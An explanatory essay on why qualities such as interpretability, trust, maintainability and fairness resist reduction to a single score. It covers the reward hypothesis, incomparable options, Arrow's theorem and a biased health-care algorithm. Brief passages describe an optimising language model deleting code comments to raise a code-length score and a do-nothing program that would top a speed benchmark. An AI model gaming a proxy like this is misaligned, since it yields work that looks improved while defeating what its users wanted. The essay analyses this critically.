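# Why interpretability, trust, maintainability and fair distribution are hard to reduce to a single objective in AI and software

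## Four qualities and the idea of a single objective

A scalar objective is a single number, rather than a list of numbers, that a person, program or training process tries to maximise. Much of computing now relies on such objectives. Developers train AI systems by scoring their outputs and adjusting the systems until the scores rise, and engineers let automated tools rewrite software for hours or days to improve some measurement. If the aim is to reduce something, such as cost or delay, a minus sign turns it into a number to maximise.

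People want to understand why an AI or software system does what it does (interpretability), to rely on it willingly (trust), to change it later without great expense (maintainability), and to see its benefits and burdens fall where they should (fair distribution). These qualities are not inherently numerical. Metrics have been proposed for each, and some are widely used, but none is generally accepted as a substitute for the quality itself.

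### Training and searching with a score

A numerical score lets a computer compare candidates without a person involved. If one candidate scores 0.62 and another 0.71, the computer can keep the second, and it can make thousands of such comparisons overnight.

Suppose a language model is being trained to write code. It writes two programs for the same task, and a test harness runs ten checks on each. One program passes eight and the other three, so they score 0.8 and 0.3. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour, this score is called the reward. A common kind of training algorithm compares each reward with the average, here 0.55, and slightly adjusts the model's internal parameters to make programs like the first more likely and programs like the second less likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about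 a program's quality, so if no test checks whether a colleague could read the code, readability affects the training only by accident.

Some tasks have an obvious reward. *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, by Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, gives the example of a stock-trading program, where the reward can be the profit or loss on each trade. It contrasts this with a self-driving car that hits a piece of street furniture. The designer has to set a reward for the collision, such as −10, −100 or −1,000,000. The choice affects how the car learns to drive, yet no figure has a good justification.

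Automated code search also uses a score, but to improve a program while the language model stays unchanged. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a prominent example, a Google DeepMind system of the same name. Any Google Cloud customer can now run it on their own code, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). The user supplies a working program and an evaluation function, which runs any candidate program and returns its score. For speed, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* uses the running time with a minus sign, so a version that takes 90 milliseconds scores −90, which is higher than the −120 for one that takes 120. The system then draws an earlier version from a database, along with a few others for inspiration, and asks a language model for an edit. It runs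 the edited version and stores it with its score. Versions with high scores are more likely to be chosen for further edits, and at the end the user takes the best one.

Optimizing for a single objective can work very well. Novikov and colleagues report a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. Willison, a software developer, describes on his blog an AI agent that tried one idea after another on a twenty-year-old codebase and improved its benchmark results by 53%. He stresses that the effort depended on 974 unit tests, small automatic checks that the program still does its job. Without such checks, a program that does nothing would score best on speed.

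Google Cloud's tool can search only when a program can score every candidate solution without human involvement. Users with several concerns can track a separate score for each or combine the scores into a weighted sum. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* nonetheless recommends starting with a single objective because one number is much simpler to reason about and debug.

### The four qualities

Running time is among the easiest things to score. Engineers can measure it with a clock, and even those who disagree about other things will read the same figure off the same machine. The measurements contain some noise, which repeated runs reduce.

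Interpretability means that someone can understand why a system does what it does. Suppose a bank turns down a loan because the applicant's debts exceed a set share of her income. The clerk can tell her so, and she can check the sum or dispute the rule. If a model with millions of parameters made the decision, the clerk could print out every parameter and still be unable to explain the refusal. Mathematicians have the same problem with automated discovery systems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) observes that these systems often produce constructions that beat the record but give little idea of why the result holds.

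Trust means willingly relying on a system, as a driver does when she follows her navigation app down an unlit road she has never seen. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) adds that this reliance takes place under uncertainty and vulnerability. The driver cannot check the route, and she could be hurt if it is wrong. The paper's definition also requires a justified belief that the system will meet the relevant expectations. Everyday trust often lacks such justification, so it is useful to have a separate word, trustworthiness, for the properties of a system that would justify trusting it.

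Maintainability means that other people can change a program later without too much work. When a tax rate changes, a new employee may be able to update one payroll program by editing a single line. In another, the old rate appears in forty places, some under misleading names, and the job takes a week. Yet today both programs print the same payslips equally fast. One of the speed-ups in Willison's example came from replacing a ready-made text scanner with hand-written code that goes through the input byte by byte. The benchmark timed the result, but no speed benchmark could show whether the next maintainer will find the new code harder to follow. Google seems aware of this limitation, since Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* lists cleaning up code to meet good engineering practice as a job unsuitable for the tool.

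Fair distribution means that benefits and burdens fall on people as they should. A new bus timetable might cut the average journey in a city by four minutes, partly by dropping the one night bus that cleaners on an outlying estate take to work. Whether that change is fair depends on how benefits and burdens should fall, and people disagree about that. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, point out that some people want rules that treat everyone alike while others want equal outcomes, and that the two generally conflict. They write that "fairness is not just a number", but concede that a simple objective may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner.

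Nobody can assess these four qualities by examining the system alone. An explanation has to make sense to its reader and serve that reader's purpose, and one that helps an engineer locate a fault may be useless to a loan applicant. Trust is a state of the user. How hard a program is to change depends on who will be working on it in five years and what their employer will want by then. A timetable affects people who have never seen the software that produced it. Running time also depends on the machine and the input, but a tester can fix those in advance and run the program again, which is not possible with next year's maintainers or the night-shift cleaners.

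### Constructs, indicators and proxies

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought to computing the terms that social scientists use when measuring things they cannot see. A construct is a quality that one wants to know about but cannot observe directly. The paper's running example is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. An indicator is something observable that people take as a sign of the construct, such as income, education or occupation. A proxy is a measure, built from one or more indicators, that stands in for the construct in a decision or in training.

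An indicator becomes a proxy when people use it in place of what it indicates. Income is a sign of socioeconomic status whether or not anyone acts on it. It becomes a proxy when a program ranks households by income and treats the result as a ranking of socioeconomic status. An artist with a fortune in the bank and no earnings then comes out near the bottom. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) makes the same point with the example of past salary used as a proxy for "employee quality".

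Researchers already use proxies for the four qualities as objectives. *FML-bench* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents that carry out machine-learning research, includes one in which the agent must make a model fairer by reducing its "demographic parity difference". This is the gap between groups in the share of people who receive a favourable prediction. The agent optimises only this gap, which is a proxy for fairness.

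### Three obstacles

A quality may be hard to reduce to a single objective for any of three different reasons. The distinction matters because better data or a cleverer formula may solve one problem without helping with another.

A suitable number may not exist. Suppose a hospital always wants the safest option and considers cost only when options are equally safe. This is a lexicographic ordering, named after the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, give this kind of preference as an example of one that a scalar cannot represent. A weighted sum fails because, however small the weight on savings, some two options will differ so little in safety that a large enough saving gives the less safe one the higher total.

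The trick does work when the top priority is counted in whole numbers. For a game-playing program, Google Cloud suggests taking the number of matches won and adding the share of available points scored, multiplied by a weight below one. Points can then break ties between programs but never outweigh a win. Safety measured as a probability of harm can change by any amount, so the same guarantee doesn't carry over to it.

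Vamplew and colleagues were responding to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had argued that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and that one scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of goals as well as different attitudes to risk. The two groups disagree over whether a single number can represent every reasonable set of priorities. The answer depends on what conditions preferences must meet to be represented this way, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats formally, and on how strict people's priorities are. A hospital that would accept one extra death in a billion operations in return for a new wing, for example, does not give patients' lives strict (lexicographic) priority over its other goals.

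In other cases a suitable number exists, but nobody can write it down or observe it yet. The hours that programmers will spend changing a payroll system over the next ten years are arguably the right measure of its maintainability, but the owner can't read the total off the timesheets until those years have passed. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes an AI system for research in machine-learning theory, reports the same problem with academic work, whose importance may become clear only years later. The system's designers therefore relied on criticism and human judgement instead of a single score.

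Even people who seem to know exactly what they want have difficulty writing a goal down. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. They concluded that users typically cannot describe their objective in full before they start, and discover parts of it by seeing what the system does with an incomplete version. An expert who cannot state a formula can often say which of two results is better, so Google Cloud suggests collecting such choices, fitting a statistical model to them and using its output as the score. This is only a partial solution, because the score reflects how the expert chose between those pairs and is therefore a proxy for the objective.

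Finally, a usable number may stop tracking the quality once something optimises it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. One example is simplicity in code, which Novikov and colleagues list among the properties that are hard to capture in an evaluation function. A user who wants simple code might reasonably reward short files, since needless length makes code harder to read. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* warns that the language model then deletes the comments, which raises the score but removes the notes that told the next programmer what the code was for. Google advises counting something closer to the program's structure, such as the number of separate paths through it. Deleting comments doesn't change that number, but a program with few paths can still be baffling to read.

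## What a single number assumes about a goal

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that people can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a plan with an even chance of 10 points or nothing has an expected total of 5. If the hypothesis is true, a suitable number always exists and designers only have to find it.

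*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out exactly when the hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full sequence of what a system observes and does. Since actions have uncertain results, the preferences also cover gambles, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. The main theorem is that a reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. Four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and the fifth, which is new, concerns time.

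### The five conditions

The first condition is completeness. Given any two options, a person must prefer one or be indifferent between them. Being indifferent means having compared the options and valued them equally, as someone might with apples and bananas. But a person who cannot say how justice compares with mercy may neither prefer one nor be indifferent, and completeness rules that out.

Transitivity means that anyone who prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, also prefers the apple to the chocolate. Without it, someone could hold the first two preferences and still prefer the chocolate to the apple. No three numbers can represent those preferences, because the apple's number would have to be both larger and smaller than the chocolate's.

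Independence concerns gambles that share an outcome. Suppose one coin gives an apple on heads and another gives a banana on heads, while both give chocolate on tails. If both coins have the same chance of heads, whatever it is, a person who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin, because the chocolate is the same either way.

Continuity requires that if a person ranks the banana between the apple and the chocolate, they would consider some gamble between the apple and the chocolate exactly as good as the banana.

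Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) show in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* how to turn preferences that meet these four conditions into a score. Suppose a person likes apples best and chocolate least, so an apple scores 1 and chocolate scores 0. If she values a banana the same as an 80% chance of an apple and a 20% chance of chocolate, the banana scores 0.8. A gamble's score is the average of its outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of banana or chocolate therefore scores 0.4, and she must rank it below an even chance of apple or chocolate, which scores 0.5. Any other score that represents her preferences in this way differs only in its zero and its unit, as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit.

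This score applies to whole histories, but a learning system collects its reward step by step, and the reward usually depends only on the latest step. The fifth condition makes such a reward possible. It requires that adding the same step to the front of two histories never reverses the preference between them, though the preference may weaken by a factor that depends only on the added step. Some sensible goals break this rule. For example, a system that writes code may be allowed to name variables in either of two styles, provided it sticks to one. Whether the second file should use underscores then depends on the first file, and a reward based only on the second file cannot capture that.

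The usual fix is to let the reward depend on a record of earlier choices, but more expressive objectives tend to be harder to work with. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including logical formulas and lists of rewards. It finds none that is both more expressive than all the others and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

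More memory does not help when one of the first four conditions fails. Independence is easy to violate by accident. Suppose a company wants the fastest programs it can get with an average readability of at least 5 out of 10. Tool A writes programs with readability 5 and speed 6, and tool B writes programs with readability 4 and speed 10, so the company has to choose A. Now suppose that, whichever it chooses, a third tool with readability 8 and speed 2 will handle a random half of the jobs. The averages become 6.5 for readability and 4 for speed with A, and 6 for both with B. Both choices now meet the requirement, so the company should switch to B, even though the third tool's half of the work is the same either way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that goals of this type, which maximise one quantity subject to a limit on the average of another, can also violate continuity.

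People also violate independence in their attitudes to risk. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites a case from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million removed from both sides, so this combination of preferences violates independence. One can call this an error or a reasonable wish for certainty. Fairness raises a similar difficulty, since a person may value giving two people an equal chance at something only one of them can have. Abel and colleagues still regard reward as a useful language for goals, but they advise checking what each condition excludes before writing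 a reward down.

### Options that resist ranking

Completeness is the condition that philosophers have criticized most directly. Suppose a bank can explain a loan decision either in one page that names the three factors that mattered most or in forty pages that cover everything. A reviewer asked which explanation makes the decision more understandable may find neither better, since the first leaves things out and few applicants would finish the second.

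The reviewer ranks neither the short explanation nor the long one above the other, but her judgments imply that they aren't equally good. If they were, any improvement to the short one should make it better than the long one. Yet after the bank rewrites a clumsy sentence in the short one, she still doesn't think it is better. If she is right, no score can represent her view, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

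This is the small-improvement argument, which Chang (2002) uses in *The possibility of parity* to deny that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Ronald de Sousa discussed an earlier version about preferences in 1974, and R. Duncan Luce had published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The best-known example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist.

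The argument rests on more than the lack of a common unit. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends calling two values incommensurable when no common unit can measure them, and two items incomparable when nothing positive can be said about how they rank. An engineer may be sure that readable code matters more than a slight gain in speed in a payroll program, without knowing how many milliseconds a clear variable name is worth. The values are incommensurable, but she can still compare the programs.

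Chang also insists that things are always better or worse in some respect. The one-page explanation may be plainly better for an applicant deciding whether to appeal, and the forty-page one for an auditor. Stating the purpose therefore resolves many hard comparisons, but it leaves the bank with one ranking for applicants, another for auditors, and none for interpretability in general.

The main reply to the small-improvement argument is that the apparent gap in the ranking is only ignorance or vagueness. On the first view, one explanation is better, but the reviewer can't tell which. On the second, "more understandable" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so it is neither true nor false that the short explanation is better. Gustafsson (2013) argues that some of the argument's comparisons may be indeterminate in this way, in which case the argument fails. *The small improvement argument* (2008)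 likewise concludes that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness. Chang instead argues that the two items are "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable besides better, worse and equal.

These views have different consequences for someone designing a score. If the reviewer is merely ignorant, a correct number exists and better evidence might reveal it. If the problem is vagueness, a designer can sharpen the term in several ways and give each a consistent score, but none of those scores is the correct one. The vagueness reply therefore defends completeness but doesn't help the designer much. If the explanations are incomparable or on a par, any score adds a judgement that the reviewer didn't make.

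Completeness has a practical defence too. Suppose the bank starts with the improved short explanation, swaps it for the long one because neither is better, and then swaps that for the original short one for the same reason. It ends up with a worse version of what it had. But the bank can avoid this by remembering its earlier choices and refusing the last swap. As the economist Amartya Sen pointed out, it can also choose sensibly without a complete ranking, by taking any option that is not worse than any other on offer.

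The way developers collect data for AI training often hides cases where people cannot rank two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that people who compare outputs generally have to pick one and cannot answer "incomparable". The resulting data look complete even when the raters' preferences are not. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proposes letting people report incomparability and connects such answers to rewards with several components.

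### Strict priorities

When there are finitely many options, a complete, transitive ranking is enough to define a score. Each option gets one point for every option it beats, so better options score higher and tied options score the same. This score doesn't yet cover gambles.

When quantities are continuous, a single score can't always represent a ranking of options, a result usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu. One example is the hospital that puts safety strictly first and considers savings only to break ties. If safety and savings can each take any value from 0 to 1, no real-valued score can represent the hospital's ranking, including the weighted sums ruled out earlier.

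To see why, suppose such a score existed. At each level of safety, the option with the most savings would score higher than the option with the least, leaving an interval between the two scores. Every option at a safer level ranks higher, so that level's interval would lie entirely above the first. Each level would therefore have its own interval, containing a fraction that no other interval contains. But mathematicians can list all fractions one after another, and they cannot list all the numbers between 0 and 1, which are the possible levels of safety. There are too few fractions for every level to have its own, so the score cannot exist.

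Rounding safety to six decimal places would make a score possible again, as counting whole matches did for the game-playing program. The difficulty returns when outcomes are uncertain, because probabilities vary continuously even with only three possible outcomes. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider a rule under which any chance of a catastrophe, however small, makes a plan worse than every safe plan. Given a good safe plan, a mediocre safe plan and the catastrophe, continuity requires some mixture of the good plan and the catastrophe to be exactly as good as the mediocre plan. No such mixture exists, because any chance of catastrophe makes the mixture worse than the mediocre plan, and with no chance of it the mixture is the good plan.

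Preferences that meet the other three conditions can always be represented instead by a list of numbers compared in order of priority. Hausner proved this result in the 1950s, and Shakerinava and colleagues extend it to decisions over time. Two numbers are enough to represent the catastrophe rule.

### Combining criteria that only rank

Merging the rankings from different criteria is difficult even when each ranking is good on its own. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, noticed that this problem has the same structure as an election, with criteria in place of voters. He was writing about how scientists weigh accuracy, simplicity and other virtues when they choose between theories, but the same mathematics applies to software.

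Suppose a city is choosing between versions A, B and C of a program that allocates housing. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C on interpretability; B, C, A on maintainability; and C, A, B on fairness. If the city compares them in pairs and prefers the version that ranks higher on most criteria, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so the overall ranking is circular.

A different rule might avoid the circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every rule for merging rankings violates at least one of four conditions. Applied to criteria, they are:

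- The rule must produce an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria happen to be.
- If one version beats another on every criterion, it must rank higher overall.
- The overall order of two versions may depend only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion may settle every comparison on which it has a strict preference.

Awarding points for places, such as two for first and one for second, breaks the third condition. If two criteria rank the versions A, B, C and the other ranks them B, C, A, then A and B tie on four points. If C then falls to last on the other criterion, A wins by five to four, although every criterion still ranks A and B in the same order. A strict priority order meets the first three conditions but violates the fourth, because the overall ranking always follows the top criterion.

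Okasha contrasts this result with the view of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, that there is no single correct procedure for choosing a scientific theory. Kuhn worried that too many procedures are acceptable, because reasonable people weight the criteria differently, whereas the Arrow-type result implies that none is acceptable. A committee that argues about weights is already assuming that it has more information about each criterion than a ranking provides.

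That assumption also offers a way around Arrow's impossibility result. Arrow's rules receive only a ranking from each criterion, and Sen showed that richer information can avoid the impossibility. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, points out that the criteria needn't share a unit. It is enough that each has a meaningful zero and no negative values, so that percentage changes make sense.

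Suppose program X runs in 100 milliseconds and has 10 separate paths through its code, while Y runs in 80 milliseconds and has 11. Lower is better on both measures. Adding the two figures gives 110 for X and 91 for Y, which favours Y. If time is measured in seconds, the sums are 10.1 for X and 11.08 for Y, which favours X. Multiplying the figures favours Y in either unit, because Y takes 20% less time and has only 10% more paths.

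This escape brings Kuhn's problem back. A team that cares more about paths could cube that figure before multiplying and would choose X. The mathematics does not determine which team is right. The escape also requires real magnitudes, but many ratings of readability or trust give only an order. A program rated 4 out of 5 is not twice as readable as one rated 2. Stegenga's reply (2015), also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, accepts the impossibility result for criteria but doubts that the necessary comparisons are often available. Okasha agrees that sometimes they are not.

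Michael Morreau objects to the first condition. He argues that if one theory is simpler than another, it is necessarily simpler, so a rule never has to handle the reverse ranking. This would apply to the number of paths in two finished programs, but not to how well they run on next year's machines. Morreau has also stated a variant of Arrow's theorem that needs only a sufficiently rich range of possible rankings, so the problem may remain even if the rankings on a few criteria are fixed. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, suggests giving each option a grade on each criterion, such as "good" or "poor", instead of a rank. Grades avoid precise magnitudes, but to combine them a team must accept that "good" for speed is comparable with "good" for fairness.

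### Whether reward is enough

The reward hypothesis is about goals, whereas the claim by Silver and colleagues that "reward is enough" is about intelligence. They argue that abilities such as perception, language and social skill could all arise in a system because they help it collect reward. For example, a squirrel that maximises its survival time needs to see, remember and plan. They regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases, and argue that a general method for maximising one reward would cover those cases too.

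Vamplew and colleagues reverse this last argument. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, but a method for single rewards may not handle lists. They add that a system that tracks several rewards separately can adapt quickly when priorities change. If a city decides that fairness matters more than speed, a system given only the combined score has no record of how much each goal contributed to it.

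Their other evidence comes from biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, which operate on different time scales. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours. This is good evidence that several internal signals are useful, but weaker evidence against Silver and colleagues, because a process with a single criterion produced those animals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the stronger claim that completeness fails in evolution, because no fact settles whether grass or grasshoppers are better. Even if so, a single grasshopper could still have complete preferences about where to feed.

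Vamplew and colleagues agree with Silver and colleagues that a single reward can produce learning, imitation and even a basic form of language. But they object that it cannot represent some priorities, and that building very capable systems this way would be unsafe even if it worked. A system can become very skilled by pursuing a number that leaves out much of what its users want, so even if Silver and colleagues are right about where intelligence comes from, that would not show that any reward captures what people mean by fairness.

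### Acting as if maximising

A defender of single objectives can reply that people who reject them use one anyway. Anyone whose choices satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions acts as if she were maximising a score, even without intending to. A bank that consistently trades completeness for brevity in its explanations has an implicit exchange rate between the two. The rate exists even if the bank refuses to write it down, and leaving it unwritten may only make it harder to criticise.

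This objection is serious, and its premise is a theorem for consistent choosers. But the theorem derives the numbers from preferences. In the fruit example, the banana got 0.8 because the person had already said which gamble she would swap it for. Two such judgements fix the whole score when there are four outcomes in strict order. The bank would need 998 judgements for a thousand possible explanations, and these would not cover the explanations it writes next year. The algorithm in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also takes preferences as its input. A score reconstructed from choices summarises decisions that someone has already made, so nobody could have written it down beforehand as a target.

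Any past behaviour can be described as maximising some score. For example, under a reward that gives 1 for whatever a system did and 0 for anything else, the system was a perfect maximiser. But such a reward gives no guidance in a new situation.

Real people are also inconsistent, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* answers that a person may have a coherent goal and still pursue it badly. That defends the theorem but weakens the as-if argument, because a score inferred from someone's behaviour will then reflect her mistakes as well as her aims. A designer must still decide which observable features should count when scoring an explanation or a program that nobody has judged yet.

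## How a stand-in measure is built

Choosing those features is one step in building a proxy. The designer first defines the construct, then chooses indicators, collects data, puts the data on a common scale, combines them and sets a threshold or target. Interpretability scores, trust questionnaires and the Maintainability Index for code all came about roughly this way. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to ranking countries on things like innovation, lists ten steps, with instructions to document the choices made at each.

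A case from American health care shows how much can depend on those choices. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so they use software to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used software products of this kind. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they could see the software's inputs and scores, the number its developers had trained it to predict, and what happened to the patients afterwards.

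### From quality to number

The construct in this case is how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Nobody can observe that directly, because it is the difference between the patient's health with the programme and without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. This is plausible, but it may be wrong for someone so ill that extra appointments make little difference.

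Need has many possible indicators, including diagnoses, blood tests and emergency visits. The developers chose a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. They had good reasons to, because sicker people usually receive more care, insurers record what they pay for, and one aim of the programme is to save money. But spending also depends on whether a patient can get to a clinic. Many indicators are ambiguous in this way. In software, frequent changes to a program suggest that someone is looking after it. But Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* that a small program may rarely change because it is finished, so counting changes can make it look abandoned.

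Collecting the data introduces errors. Some are random, and repeated measurement reduces them. The average of many readings from an unbiased ruler approaches a person's true height. Other errors are systematic. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would not correct that. The health-care software learned from insurance claims, which record the treatment patients received but not treatment they needed and didn't get.

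Indicators in different units need a common scale before anyone can combine them. One method, min-max scaling, gives the best candidate 1, the worst 0 and the others something in between. Suppose three programs have 10, 12 and 20 separate paths through their code, and fewer is better. They score 1, 0.8 and 0. If a fourth program with 110 paths joins the comparison, the first three score 1, 0.98 and 0.9, so the program with 20 paths rises from 0 to 0.9 without any change to its code. The OECD handbook warns that extreme values can become unintended benchmarks.

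The hospital used percentiles, which are less sensitive to extreme values but discard the distances between them. Two patients one percentile apart may have almost the same predicted spending or very different amounts. A scale can also express a view about how much a gain is worth. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index takes the logarithm of a country's telephone and electricity figures, so that further gains count for less in countries that already have plenty.

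The next step is to decide how much each indicator counts. Gross domestic product weights goods and services by their prices, and economists have a developed theory of what prices mean. There is no comparable theory for working out how many unclear variable names are as bad as one missing test. In the health-care software, training set how much each input counted to make predictions of future spending as accurate as possible. The inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race.

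A threshold then turns the score into a decision. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether enrolment would help. A percentile threshold fixes the share of patients who qualify, however ill the population is that year. It also treats patients just above and just below it differently, even though their scores are almost the same.

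### When a high score makes up for a low one

The formula for combining indicators can decide which option ranks first. Suppose a company scores two payroll programs from 0 to 100 on their tests, their comments and how up to date their software libraries are.

| Program | Tests | Comments | Libraries | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 80 | 1 | 60.3 | 20 |
| Y | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

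The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three, which puts X ahead. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root. For X, that is the cube root of 8,000 (100 × 80 × 1), or 20, which puts Y well ahead.

The two formulas differ in how far a surplus in one indicator can make up for a deficit in another, which the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* calls compensability. Under the arithmetic mean, one extra point for comments makes up for one point lost on libraries. Under the geometric mean, percentage changes matter, so a rise of a quarter in X's comments score, from 80 to 100, would make up only for a fall in its libraries score from 1 to 0.8. Raising the libraries score from 1 to 2 would lift X's geometric mean from 20 to about 25, but its arithmetic mean by only a third of a point.

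Which formula is better depends on how the parts of the construct relate. If outdated libraries will stop the program from running after the next system update, good comments can't make up for them, so a formula that penalises a near-zero score is more accurate. But tests and comments can partly replace each other, since a newcomer can learn what the code should do from either. Jacobs and Wallach use the term structural validity for whether a formula reflects such relationships.

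The formula's effect also depends on earlier steps, such as scaling. Min-max scaling gives the worst candidate on each indicator a 0, and a geometric mean then gives that candidate 0 overall, even if it was only slightly worse than the rest. The OECD handbook recommends recalculating the results with different scales, weights and formulas. If the ranking changes, as it does for X and Y, the builder has to justify the formula before anyone can rely on the top-ranked candidate.

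### Testing what a score measures

The first check is reliability, meaning whether a measure gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next under a model based on pupils' test results. They also discuss the British benefits system Universal Credit, which added up the wages a claimant received within a month. A worker paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. Starting the month on another day would have produced a different figure, so a reliability test could have exposed the fault.

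A reliable measure may still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which a measure reflects its construct. It has several aspects, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that none can be settled with a simple yes or no. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models that grade the output of other models.

Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else. Medical spending has poor content validity as a measure of health because it also depends on the patient's access to care.

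A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with other measures of the same construct that have already been shown to be sound. A model like the one that scored Clifford gave a low score to another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, whom her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all rated highly. Measures can also agree and still be flawed. Tools that use arrests to estimate the risk of reoffending will tend to agree with one another, but they all miss crimes that lead to no arrest.

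A measure has predictive validity if it predicts other things that should go with the construct but that the builder left out of the measure. This is different from predicting the chosen indicator well, as the health-care software did with cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3% before rounding. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

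Obermeyer and colleagues traced the gap to the use of spending as the indicator. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated an average of $1,801 less in spending a year. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers mention other possible causes, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. Predicting spending more accurately would not have solved the problem, because the software would have reproduced this difference in spending more closely. Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain the failure, because spending and need already differed in the records before anyone had a reason to manipulate the score.

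Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use a measure. Jacobs and Wallach follow Samuel Messick, who introduced the idea and regarded consequences as fundamental to validity because they reflect values that are part of how people understand the construct. At the hospital, Black patients made up only 17.7% of those the software automatically identified for the programme. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill, the Black share rose to 46.5%.

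Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each band of scores.

### Replacing the indicator

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that removed the health gap directly. To test the effect of a different indicator, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new versions of the software that differed only in what they were trained to predict. In the table, "avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays, and the figures describe the patients each version placed in roughly the top 3%.

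| What the software predicts | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The three versions made highly correlated predictions, and a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the Black share of the group almost doubled between the first version and the last. The drawback was that the version that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients.

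A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. It counts anaemia and kidney failure as one condition each, although they may need very different amounts of care. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may also have unrecorded illnesses. Unequal access to care could therefore distort this measure too, though probably less than it distorts spending.

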